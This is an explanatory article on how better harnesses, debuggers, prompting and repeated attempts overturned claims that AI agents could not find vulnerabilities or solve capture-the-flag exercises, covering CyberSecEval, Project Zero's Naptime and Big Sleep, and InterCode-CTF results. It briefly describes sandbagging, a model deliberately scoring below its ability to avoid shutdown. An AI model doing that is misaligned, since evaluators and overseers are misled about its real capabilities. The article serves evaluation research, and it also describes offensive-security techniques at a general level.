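# How better tools, harnesses and prompting overturned findings that AI agents could not do a task

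## What it means to say that an AI agent cannot do a task

Capability evaluations test what an AI model can do. Companies, government institutes and academic groups run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many of the tests concern computer hacking. Several early evaluations led to negative conclusions because the models found almost no software flaws or solved only the easiest practice exercises. Some of those conclusions were overturned when other teams gave the same or similar models better tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or a larger budget, and scores rose sharply. This happened within months to the negative conclusion from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta.

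Whether the early findings were wrong or only badly worded depends on what failed. Each test was of a model combined with a prompt, a harness and any tools it was given, so a failure was a failure of that whole combination.

### Model, harness and agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file, run a program or recall an earlier conversation. To have it do a task, engineers connect it to ordinary software that sends it text, carries out the actions it proposes and sends back the results. This software is called a harness, or in many papers a scaffold. An agent is a model running in a harness that lets it act and see what happens. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of such systems, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write this as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where A is the agent, M the model and H the harness.

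*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a request to run the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The model may then make another tool call, perhaps to edit the file. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of a tool call.

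All of this counts as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. The model keeps nothing between calls to it, so the harness has to supply the history again each time. The harness also has to keep that history short enough to fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can handle at once. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, a step that Bolin calls compaction.

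Someone had to decide how each of these steps would work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that every score on such a test depends on both the model and the harness, even though the score is usually published under the model's name alone. Any part of the harness can make an attempt fail for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge of the subject.

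| Part of the harness | What it does | A failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | States the task and the rules | A bug cuts off the last lines of the instructions, and the model never receives the name of the file it should examine. |
| Tools | Run commands, open web pages, inspect programs | The model picks out a suspicious piece of code but has no debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows its memory, with which to check the suspicion. |
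| Memory | Carries results from one step to later ones | A summary drops a password that the agent found thirty steps earlier. |
| Parsing of commands | Turns the model's text into something a computer can run | The model writes the right command with a bracket missing, and the harness discards it. |
| Retries | Determine what follows an error | The network fails once, and the harness records a failed attempt. |
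| Stopping rule | Ends the attempt at a limit on steps, time or text | The attempt ends one command short of the answer. |

The limit on text is the token budget, after the tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model reads and writes.

### Two kinds of hacking test

A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, is a security puzzle in which the player has to find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system or file. An easy one might hide the text `flag{blue_kettle}` in a photograph's comment field, which picture viewers do not normally display. A player who thinks of listing all the readable text in the file finds the flag in seconds. Harder exercises require the player to work out what a program does without its source code, or to take control of it. *Language Agents as Hackers* introduced InterCode-CTF, a widely used collection of 100 such exercises.

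Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and showing that it is real. For example, a program might ask for a name and set aside memory for 16 characters without checking the length of the input. If a visitor types 500 characters, the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory and the program crashes. To discover this flaw, an agent has to notice the missing check and then supply an input that causes the crash.

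A computer can score both kinds of task. For the CTF, it compares the submitted string with the stored flag. For the flaw, it runs the program on the submitted input and checks whether it crashes. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for using CTFs in safety tests. The agent has either captured the flag or not, so scoring is fast and needs no judge.

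An agent receives a zero whether it had no idea how to approach the photograph or gave a correct command that the harness discarded. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the trajectory, the full record of the attempt, which includes the model's reasoning, its actions and the responses it received.

### Counting attempts

Language models usually generate text with an element of chance, so the same agent can fail an exercise in the morning and solve it in the afternoon. Many evaluators therefore allow several attempts. A score @k counts a task as solved if the best of k attempts solves it, and @1 means a single attempt. If each attempt at one task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

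1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a probability p = 0.1 of solving a task on each attempt, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in k = 10 independent attempts. All ten attempts will fail about 35% of the time, so ten failures in a row are weak evidence that p is zero.

The formula applies to a single task, so putting the average for a whole test into it gives the wrong answer. If p is 0.2 for half the tasks and 0 for the other half, the average is again 0.1, but the expected score @10 is about 45%.

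Counting only the best attempt is fair for some dangers but not others. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for safety testing, advises allowing many attempts where that fits the danger under study. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can try a thousand times without risk. An intruder in a live network may set off an alarm with the first mistake, so @1, the success rate on a single attempt, is a better measure of that danger.

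### From a failed test to a claim of inability

A failure-based inability claim is a claim that a model cannot do something, supported only by the fact that it failed when tested. Written out, the inference has this form:

1. The model failed at the task in this harness, with this prompt, this budget and this number of attempts.
2. Therefore the model cannot do the task.

A model's failure on a test shows that it cannot do the task only if a model able to do the task would have succeeded under the same conditions. Supporting that assumption requires elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. The difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation could reach is called the elicitation gap. When the gap is large, the model may be able to do the task even though the test recorded its failure accurately.

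*Language Agents as Hackers* reported a preliminary finding that language agents were "not able to perform multi-step cybersecurity tasks out-of-the-box". The phrase "out-of-the-box" restricts the finding to agents that nobody had adapted to the work. Without it, the sentence would be a claim about the models themselves, which the experiment cannot support. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues more generally that a capability claim is really about one testing configuration if it omits the elicitation conditions. It also cites an observation by Apollo Research, an AI evaluation group, that models which fail without tools or a harness often succeed under better elicitation.

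A model can do a task if it does the task under some conditions, so one success is enough to show that it can. Saying that it cannot means that no such conditions exist, or at least none that a determined person could arrange. This is harder to show, because a failed test rules out only the conditions that the testers tried.

Psychologists who study people and animals distinguish competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (the observed behavior). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply this distinction to language models. In one of their examples, a student fails to solve a mathematics problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. They also discuss a finding that people handled long, nested sentences better than language models. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received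 only the task. When a later experimenter added a few worked examples to the prompt, models did as well as the people or better.

But it is not always obvious which aids are incidental. Millière and Rathkopf also discuss letter puzzles on which models did worse when experimenters scrambled the alphabet. Some researchers took the drop as a sign that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Scores alone cannot establish whether counting is part of the skill or a separate obstacle. The question is easier to answer in security work, because human specialists routinely use debuggers, scripts and long sessions, so a test that withholds them does not measure the ability to do the job.

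*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one passed test does not establish a capacity, just as one failed test does not disprove it. A model may pass an exercise because it memorised the published solution, much as a student may pass by cheating. A genuine success proves that the agent can do that task, under those conditions, at least sometimes, but not that it is reliable or skilled at other tasks. Still, a success is better evidence of ability than a failure is of inability, because an evaluator who suspects memorisation can change the exercise and test again, whereas after a failure there is always another harness that nobody has tried.

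Testing an agent on more tasks only partly helps to explain why it fails. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because the cause may be an unlucky output, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. It recommends looking for stable patterns across groups of similar items. This averages out bad luck but does not correct for a missing debugger, which affects every task and so produces a very stable pattern of failure.

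Refusal, sandbagging and unreliability can also look like inability in a table of scores. A model may refuse a task, often because of its safety training, and its score then doesn't show whether it could have done the work. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately scores below its real ability for a strategic purpose, such as avoiding shutdown. An unreliable model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so a test with a single attempt may record only a failure.

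### Why such claims matter

Inability claims have been used not only to rank models but also to argue that a model is safe to release, where an error matters more. Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, define an inability argument as the claim that a system is not capable of some harmful act even without any safeguards. They wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on such arguments, explicit or implicit. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with systems that might covertly pursue goals of their own, gives the same account of developers' practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that the first formal safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, would also rest on inability, arguing that a model is safe because it stays below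 a set of capability thresholds.

The template by Goemans and colleagues, meant for both regulators and developers, shows how test scores can be used to argue that an AI system does not create a particular danger. One example of such a danger is that the system enables a technical person without security training to find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a security apprentice could. Nobody can test that directly, so the template uses capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises in finding and exploiting flaws as a proxy, and sets the threshold at the apprentice's level. If the untrained person does not reach that level with the system's help, the conclusion is that the system does not create the danger.

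Failure alone does not show that an AI agent cannot do a task, so careful versions of the argument require more evidence. Goemans and colleagues require evidence of adequate elicitation. At the most demanding standard, this means adding tools, improving the harness and training the model further on relevant examples until more effort brings little gain. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires failure even after such training, and grounds to think that the inability will last throughout the period of use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* acknowledges that sufficient elicitation is hard to achieve and verify, partly because the techniques improve so quickly.

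Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished CTF exercises for *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. The model solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. They concluded that current frontier AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale, and did not yet give them breakthrough capabilities. They also drew on other evidence, including an analysis of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The test's evidence against breakthrough capabilities was 39 failures by one model. Evaluators stop improving their harness when they write up the result, but anyone with access to the model afterwards can continue that work.

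## Vulnerability discovery: the same model with a debugger and room to reason

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) reported in April that language models did badly at attacking small, deliberately flawed programs. By June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, had used a better harness to raise the score of one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests. A reversal is a later success on a task where an earlier test reported failure or near-failure, and this is a same-model reversal because only the conditions around the model changed.

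### What Meta tested and concluded

Bhatt and colleagues wrote software that randomly generates small vulnerable programs, most of them about 100 lines long. Because the programs were new, a model could not have memorised the answers. The software also produced a working solution for each program, so the tests were solvable. According to *Vulnerability Exploitation*, Meta's documentation for the tests, a computer runs each program with the model's answer as input and scores the result between 0 and 1.

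Two groups of tests matter here. In the buffer overflow tests, an input that is too long overwrites a number stored next to the space set aside for it. A model earned half a point for changing the number at all and a full point for changing it to a value in a narrow range. In one published sample, the number starts at 11 and has to end up between 8,316 and 8,337. The other group, which Glazunov and Brand call advanced memory corruption, covers a wider variety of memory errors, and the model has to make the program crash.

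GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on buffer overflow and 0.16 on memory corruption. It averaged about 0.66 on puzzles that asked for a string satisfying a list of conditions, but those gave partial credit for each condition met. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models "have a ways to go before performing well on this benchmark" and were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence in computer security. They expected scores to rise as models became better at programming in general.

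That is a fairly careful conclusion, limited to one benchmark at one point in time. Later accounts stated it more broadly. Hugging Face's *CyberSecEval 2*, a post introducing the public leaderboard for the tests, replaced "this benchmark" with end-to-end exploit challenges in general. Glazunov and Brand quoted the original wording in full, but later summarised it as a finding that models were "simply incapable" of vulnerability research with any effectiveness, which is a stronger claim than Meta had made.

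The answer format received far less attention. The model saw the whole source file and had to reply in JSON, a rigid data format, with its proposed input as the only field. Glazunov and Brand point out that this left no room for reasoning. Bhatt and colleagues mention the format in a footnote, explaining that they used GPT-4 Turbo because the older GPT-4 could not produce JSON. They asked each model several times but averaged the results, so one success among several failures counted for little. Their figures therefore estimate pass@1, the chance that a model succeeds on a single attempt.

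### What Naptime changed

Glazunov and Brand liked the tasks, in which a plausible but vague explanation earns no credit, but thought the test conditions were unrealistically hard. A human researcher guesses where a flaw might be, tries an input, looks at what happened and tries again. They had been building a harness around this way of working since mid-2023, and called it Project Naptime because it might one day let them nap while it did their jobs.

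Five principles guided Naptime's design, and each removed a different obstacle. The simplest is space for reasoning. Models of that generation worked through problems by writing out the steps, so a format that allowed only a final answer forced them to calculate lengths and positions without intermediate steps. Naptime let the model write as much as it needed.

An interactive environment lets a model recover from near misses. In Meta's test, an input one character too short ended the attempt, just as an input based on a complete misunderstanding did. In Naptime, the model had up to 16 steps to run the program, see the result and correct its input.

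Following the principle of specialised tools, Naptime gives the model tools for work that language models do unreliably on their own. A code browser displays the source of any named function and shows where other code uses it. A Python tool performs exact calculations and builds inputs byte by byte, and a debugger lets the model observe the target program as it runs. The Python tool matters because hitting that range between 8,316 and 8,337 requires converting a number into the exact bytes that represent it.

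Glazunov and Brand call the fourth principle perfect verification. The model reports success through a tool, and the harness itself then checks for the crash or the required score, so a confident but mistaken report does not count as a success. The same tool lets the model give up when it can make no further progress.

Verification also makes the last principle, the sampling strategy, practical. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several theories about a program within one trajectory, but found this very inefficient, so they ran several independent trajectories instead, each free to follow a different theory. The harness detects a success automatically, so nobody has to read twenty reports to find the one that worked.

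An example they published in full shows how these parts combine. The program expected a number, then a length, then a text of that length, and it copied the text into a space that held 32 characters. Under Meta's prompt, GPT-4 replied with four Bs followed by a row of As. The program would have read the first four As as the length, a value of more than a billion, and stopped because the text was far too short.

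In Naptime, GPT-4 made nearly the same mistake. It read the relevant functions one after another, correctly identified the unchecked copy as the flaw, and used Python to build an input long enough to overflow the space. But it left out the number at the beginning, so the program again read a run of As as the length. This time the debugger returned the error message. GPT-4 worked out that its input was misaligned, added the missing number and reran the program, which crashed. The whole run took ten tool calls. Glazunov and Brand chose this example, so it doesn't show how often a second try succeeded after a first one failed, but in this case GPT-4 understood the flaw and would still have failed the test if allowed only one answer.

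### Buffer overflow: from 0.05 to 1.00

The headline figure compares the average score from single attempts with the best score from ten. To separate the effect of extra attempts from the effect of Naptime, Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's original prompt, scored it over 1, 10 and 20 attempts, and then did the same with Naptime.

| Buffer overflow tests | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
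|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 when Glazunov and Brand repeated the original test, compared with 0.05 in Meta's. Both scores are close to zero, and the difference matters only for their claim that Naptime improved performance by up to 20 times. The factor would be 50 if measured from their own baseline, but ratios based on such small scores are not very informative.

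Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.20 out of 1, but the model fully solved none of the tests. Every success in those runs earned half a point, which a model could get just by producing an input whose length fell within a four-byte range. GPT-4 Turbo did this at least once in about 40% of the tests. The two GPT models scored higher than the two Gemini models because their answers varied more, so they hit the range more often by luck. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with the original prompt to level off around 0.50, however many attempts were allowed.

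With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.71 with one attempt per test. Even if every other test earned half a point, it must have fully solved at least 42% of them to reach that average. The number of guesses cannot explain the improvement over Meta's test. The model can try several inputs within the 16 steps of a Naptime attempt, but 20 separate guesses without feedback had produced no full solutions in Meta's test. With ten Naptime attempts, the score rose to 1.00.

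So most of the rise came from the harness, and the rest came from extra attempts. It is harder to say which part of the harness was responsible, because Naptime introduced written reasoning, tools and feedback together, and Glazunov and Brand did not report runs with one of them switched off. Perhaps reasoning alone would have been enough for many of the tests.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's own model, was not in Meta's paper, but its gain was similarly large, from 0.02 to 0.99 with 20 attempts in each condition.

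### Memory corruption: from 0.24 to 0.76

Glazunov and Brand announced a second record, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on the memory corruption tests. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76, but Meta's paper gave that model only 0.16. The 0.24 belongs to a different model. Hugging Face's *exploit tests*, the file of scores behind the public leaderboard, lists 0.2356 for Mistral Small, the highest score of the ten models in the file.

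The best score rose from 0.24 before Naptime to 0.76 after it, but this increase doesn't measure the harness's contribution because both the model and the harness changed, which makes this a mixed reversal. Glazunov and Brand also tried to run Mistral's models in Naptime, but could not get the multi-step set-up to work reliably with Mistral's service, so the model behind the 0.24 has no published Naptime score. The increase was nevertheless repeated as an effect of the harness. For example, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), a paper on capture-the-flag exercises, credits agent design with improving Meta's scores from 24% to 76%.

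GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 when Glazunov and Brand repeated the original test. Their first change was to compile the test programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Without such a tool, a program can damage its own memory and keep running, and a correct answer is then counted as a failure. Adding AddressSanitizer doubled the score to 0.32 with the same model. Twenty attempts raised it to 0.42, and Naptime with 20 attempts raised it to 0.76.

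Even these numbers were too high. While reviewing the results, Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the generated programs had a much easier solution than Meta had intended. A small function aborted the program if any character was not of an expected type, so a model could often cause a crash by supplying an unexpected character. They removed the check and ran everything again.

| GPT-4 Turbo on memory corruption | Original tests | Corrected tests |
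|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| With better crash detection, 1 attempt | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| With better crash detection, 20 attempts | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.76 | 0.55 |

At 20 attempts, the fair comparison is 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it. The advantage shrinks from 0.34 to 0.23, which is still substantial. GPT-4 Turbo also no longer holds the record, because Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.58 on the corrected tests. Mistral Small's 0.24 has no corrected version and may include successes from the same shortcut.

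How much each change in the table adds depends on the order in which the changes are made, because tools and repeated attempts each did fairly little alone and much more together. On the corrected tests, Naptime adds 0.23 if the 20 attempts come first. If Naptime comes first, it adds only 0.06, and the attempts then add 0.23.

The scores without Naptime suggest why. If GPT-4 Turbo had had the same 26% chance of success on every corrected test, ten attempts would have solved about 95% of them. Instead, ten attempts solved 32%, and ten more added nothing. So the model solved roughly a quarter of the tests fairly dependably and almost never solved about two thirds of them. Anyone who saw it fail one of those twenty times might reasonably have concluded that the test was beyond it. With Naptime, the same model solved at least another 23% of all the tests.

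### Models that gained little from the tools

On buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's older and weaker model, scored 0.19 with 20 attempts at the original prompt and 0.21 with 20 attempts in Naptime. On the corrected memory corruption tests, its score rose modestly with 20 attempts and fell slightly with one.

| Model, corrected memory corruption tests | Better crash detection @1 | Naptime @1 | Better crash detection @20 | Naptime @20 |
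|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before a richer environment helps it much. In Naptime, the model has to request the right source code, write valid Python, run the target and report the result, all without a serious mistake. Smaller models often fail at one of these steps. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tools than without them when it had only one attempt, possibly because more could go wrong.

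But some of the weakness came from a missing instruction. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests never mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw. It contained a program that prints a score, and the model had to work out that no ordinary input could produce the winning score. Glazunov and Brand kept this omission in Naptime for comparison. When they read the trajectories, they saw that it was hindering the smaller models, so they added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and use it to make the program print a score of 1.0. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Google models, improved from 0.26 to 0.72 at 20 attempts.

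The tools, model and number of attempts had not changed. GPT-4 Turbo had reached 1.00 without the sentence, so the larger model evidently worked out the purpose of the test from the code. Gemini 1.5 Flash's original score had therefore partly measured whether it could do the same. Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to benefit as well, but did not report testing this. Its score of 0.21 is thus poor evidence that it could not solve these tests, even with a debugger.

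The other Naptime scores could also be improved. With 40 attempts at the original memory corruption tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.53 to 0.67 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.60 to 0.68. Gemini 1.5 Pro also reached 0.76 with 20 attempts when Glazunov and Brand allowed it 32 steps instead of 16, an early sign of how much a larger budget can matter. They had not searched extensively for the best settings, since a high score on this benchmark was not their main goal.

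### Meta's next report

In July 2024, about a month after Naptime, Meta published its next set of tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The researchers again had each model answer without tools or a chance to revise. Meta's Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%, which they called incremental progress, not a breakthrough. They acknowledged that Naptime had shown that tools and a better harness could improve the results, and said they planned to explore this in future work.

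The same section of their report nevertheless describes multi-step reasoning with feedback from analysis tools as "beyond the current capabilities of LLMs". Taken literally, this was already false, because GPT-4 Turbo had done it in Naptime. But the sentence concerns real-world programs, which are far larger than the test programs, and Naptime had provided no evidence about those. Wan and colleagues' claim that nothing yet showed AI outperforming ordinary tools and manual work on real software was better supported, and Project Zero would have agreed with it.

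Meta also let Llama 3 models attack a simulated Windows server on their own. In 85 runs, every attempt to exploit a flaw failed, and Meta judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low. It acknowledged that it had not tried more advanced prompting or an agentic framework, and that users who did might have more success. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) cites this limitation and compares the minimal harness with the one in the earlier vulnerability tests, whose results other researchers had since substantially surpassed. Meta's low estimate of the risk still rested partly on the kind of harness that had just proved misleading.

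### From test programs to SQLite

Glazunov and Brand described what the models could do as rather basic vulnerability research, and thought that substantial progress was still necessary before such tools would meaningfully affect a security researcher's daily work. Each test program contained a flaw, and the model always knew how its input would reach the program. In a large system, much of the work is finding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control. Their view in June 2024 on whether models were about to change computer security was close to the one Meta had expressed in April.

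Within months, Naptime had grown into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the Big Sleep agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database engine that many other programs use (Google Project Zero, 2024). The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw had appeared in any official release. The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

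The method avoided part of the difficulty that Glazunov and Brand had described. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones, and gave the agent a description of each remaining change along with the altered lines. They asked it to look for related problems that the change had left unfixed, rather than search all of SQLite. Human researchers also work this way, because a flaw in one place often means there are similar flaws elsewhere. Each change gave the agent a starting point, so people had already partly decided where it should look.

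The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent formed a theory about the change and tried to test it by adapting an existing example, but the example relied on a component missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent read the error message, searched the code for a built-in component that could serve the same purpose, and wrote a new test around it. This test crashed the program because a function mishandled one special value and could write outside the memory set aside for it. The flaw differed slightly from the one the agent had been looking for, which it had described only vaguely. Once it had a crash to examine, the agent explained the cause accurately and produced a report that the team considered almost ready to send.

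Gemini 1.5 Pro is also the model that scored 0.02 on Meta's buffer overflow tests after 20 attempts with the original prompt. Someone relying on that score would have ruled out the discovery in SQLite.

The team asked why ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, had missed the flaw. One widely used fuzzing set-up left out the relevant component, and another contained an older version of the code without the flaw. The team then ran a well-known fuzzer, AFL, on a suitable copy of SQLite for 150 CPU-hours and did not find it. But AFL is poorly suited to database commands, since most of the inputs it generates are not valid commands. The team thought a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. They did not say how many code changes the agent had examined without result, so its success rate is unknown.

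Google Cloud reported that Big Sleep, working with information from Google's threat analysts, later helped to identify a critical SQLite vulnerability that only attackers knew about, and that Google had stopped them from exploiting it. By September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had reported, based on statistics on disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities, that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit them.

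## Capture-the-flag exercises: what prompting, retries and outside teams added

The Naptime results came from one team testing one set of generated programs. Several teams have run their own agents on InterCode-CTF, the collection of 100 capture-the-flag exercises from *Language Agents as Hackers*. The reported success rate rose from 40% in 2023 to 95% in December 2024, partly because teams counted fewer exercises, allowed more attempts and used newer models. But the same model, GPT-4o, solved about half the exercises in ten attempts with the old harness and more than nine tenths in five attempts with a new one.

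### One benchmark, several ways of counting

The exercises come from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. Each gives the agent an instruction and usually some files, such as an image, a program or an encrypted message. In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) built the original harness, a plain loop that lets the model run Linux commands for a limited number of turns. Even this simple loop helped a lot on a separate set of database questions, where GPT-4 got 9.1% right with one turn and 73.7% with ten.

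*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, by the AI safety group Palisade Research, lists its own score on InterCode-CTF beside three earlier ones.

| Agent | Date | Exercises solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness with GPT-4 | 2023 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind's agent with Gemini 1.0 | March 2024 | 24 of 81 | 30% |
| EnIGMA, with interactive tools | September 2024 | 72 of 100 | 72% |
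| Palisade's agent, five attempts | December 2024 | 81 of 85 | 95% |

Palisade left out 15 exercises. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the agent to look at a picture, and one concerned a website that had since changed. When Palisade reran the original design with GPT-4, the agent solved 40 of the remaining 85, or 47%. It had solved the same number in 2023, so the smaller denominator accounts for seven points of the rise. Leaving out impossible exercises is reasonable, although some of these may have been possible in 2023.

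Teams disagree about which exercises are impossible. According to Palisade, DeepMind left out the same 15 and seven more. That would leave 78, but DeepMind's published score is out of 81. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) kept 90, and *unix-ctf* (2026) still counts all 100. Wei and colleagues discarded Task 1 because they found an essential file missing, but Palisade's agent solved it. The agent tried several times to list the files in a disk image, found the right one and printed the flag.

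Palisade's reported 100% in binary exploitation (taking control of a program by feeding it malicious input) rests on one exercise. The original agent had solved none of the four exercises of this type. Palisade excluded three of them and solved the fourth. The evidence is much better for reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), where the score rose from 7 of 27 to 25 of 26. In cryptography it rose from 4 of 19 to 14 of 15.

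### EnIGMA's interactive tools

A simple harness runs a command, waits for it to finish and returns the output. This doesn't work for a debugger, which stays open and waits for the next instruction. It also doesn't work for the many exercises that require the agent to exchange a series of messages with a remote server. *EnIGMA* introduces an agent whose tools keep such sessions open while the model decides what to do next, and reports that these tools substantially improved the agent's performance.

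*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the agent's commands. Some start a debugging session, set a breakpoint (where the program should pause), move forward a few instructions or let the program continue. Others open a connection, send a line of text or raw bytes, or close the connection. The agent can also translate a compiled program back into something closer to source code.

Palisade instead barred interactive programs, including text editors, to keep its agent simple and reliable, and scored 95% to EnIGMA's 72%. The result supports Palisade's conclusion that interactive tools were not necessary for strong performance on this benchmark. It does not show that the tools were useless, because the two scores are not comparable. If EnIGMA solved none of the 15 exercises that Palisade later excluded, its 72 successes would be 85% of the remaining 85. Palisade's agent also had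 five attempts, while Wei and colleagues list EnIGMA among the tests without repeated attempts.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, tested many models on 91 of the exercises using a later version of the EnIGMA harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 87% with a single attempt at each. Another design, in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), beat the original agent in every type of exercise. So there was more than one way to improve on the original harness.

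### Ten attempts with the old harness

Palisade began by measuring how much of the failure was bad luck. It gave the original agent up to ten attempts at each exercise, resetting the agent and its computer each time. This raised the number of exercises GPT-4 solved from 40 to 53, or 62% of the total.

GPT-4's failures were concentrated in particular exercises, as they were on the memory corruption tests. If it had had the same 47% chance of success on every exercise, it would have been expected to solve over 99% of them within ten attempts, but 32 of the 85 remained unsolved. An exercise that GPT-4 had a 30% chance of solving on each attempt would remain unsolved after ten attempts only 3% of the time. Most of the 32 must have been much harder than that for GPT-4 in this harness, and another ten attempts would probably have added little.

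GPT-4o's score rose from 26 to 43. Although it is the newer model, it did worse than GPT-4 with both one attempt and ten. Palisade doesn't explain this, but the command format is a plausible cause, because returning to the old format later hurt GPT-4o more than any other change to the harness.

GPT-4o failed 42 exercises on all ten attempts, which would normally be good statistical evidence that the agent could not do them.

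### How Palisade rebuilt the agent

Palisade's researchers examined the logs of the early runs and changed what seemed to be hindering the agent. The original agent could see only its last five commands and their outputs, and the harness cut each output after 500 characters. If the agent opened a long file, it saw only the beginning, and lost that after five more commands. The new harness kept the whole history and allowed 3,500 characters per output. Without that limit, about a tenth of the outputs would have overflowed the model's context window.

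The harness could not read some of GPT-4o's commands, so Palisade next switched on structured output, a feature of OpenAI's service that makes a model's response follow a specified format. GPT-4o then wrote valid commands more often, ran Python code more reliably and submitted flags in the correct form.

The researchers also noted which programs the model tried to use and installed them in advance. One was exiftool, which displays information stored in a photograph, such as the hidden comment in the easy exercise described earlier. Others crack passwords, extract hidden files or inspect recorded network traffic. The researchers then moved the agent to Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, and added a program that tries common attacks on RSA encryption.

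The next change was to the prompting. In a design called Plan&Solve, the harness first lists the files in the working folder, because the exercises rarely say which files matter. The model writes a plan from the task description and this list, follows it one command at a time, and plans again before the sixth turn. Plan&Solve beat the original agent, but a strategy called ReAct did better. ReAct prompts the model to write a thought before each command, so that it interprets the last output before deciding what to do. Palisade's first version of ReAct, using GPT-4o and ten turns, solved 83% of the exercises.

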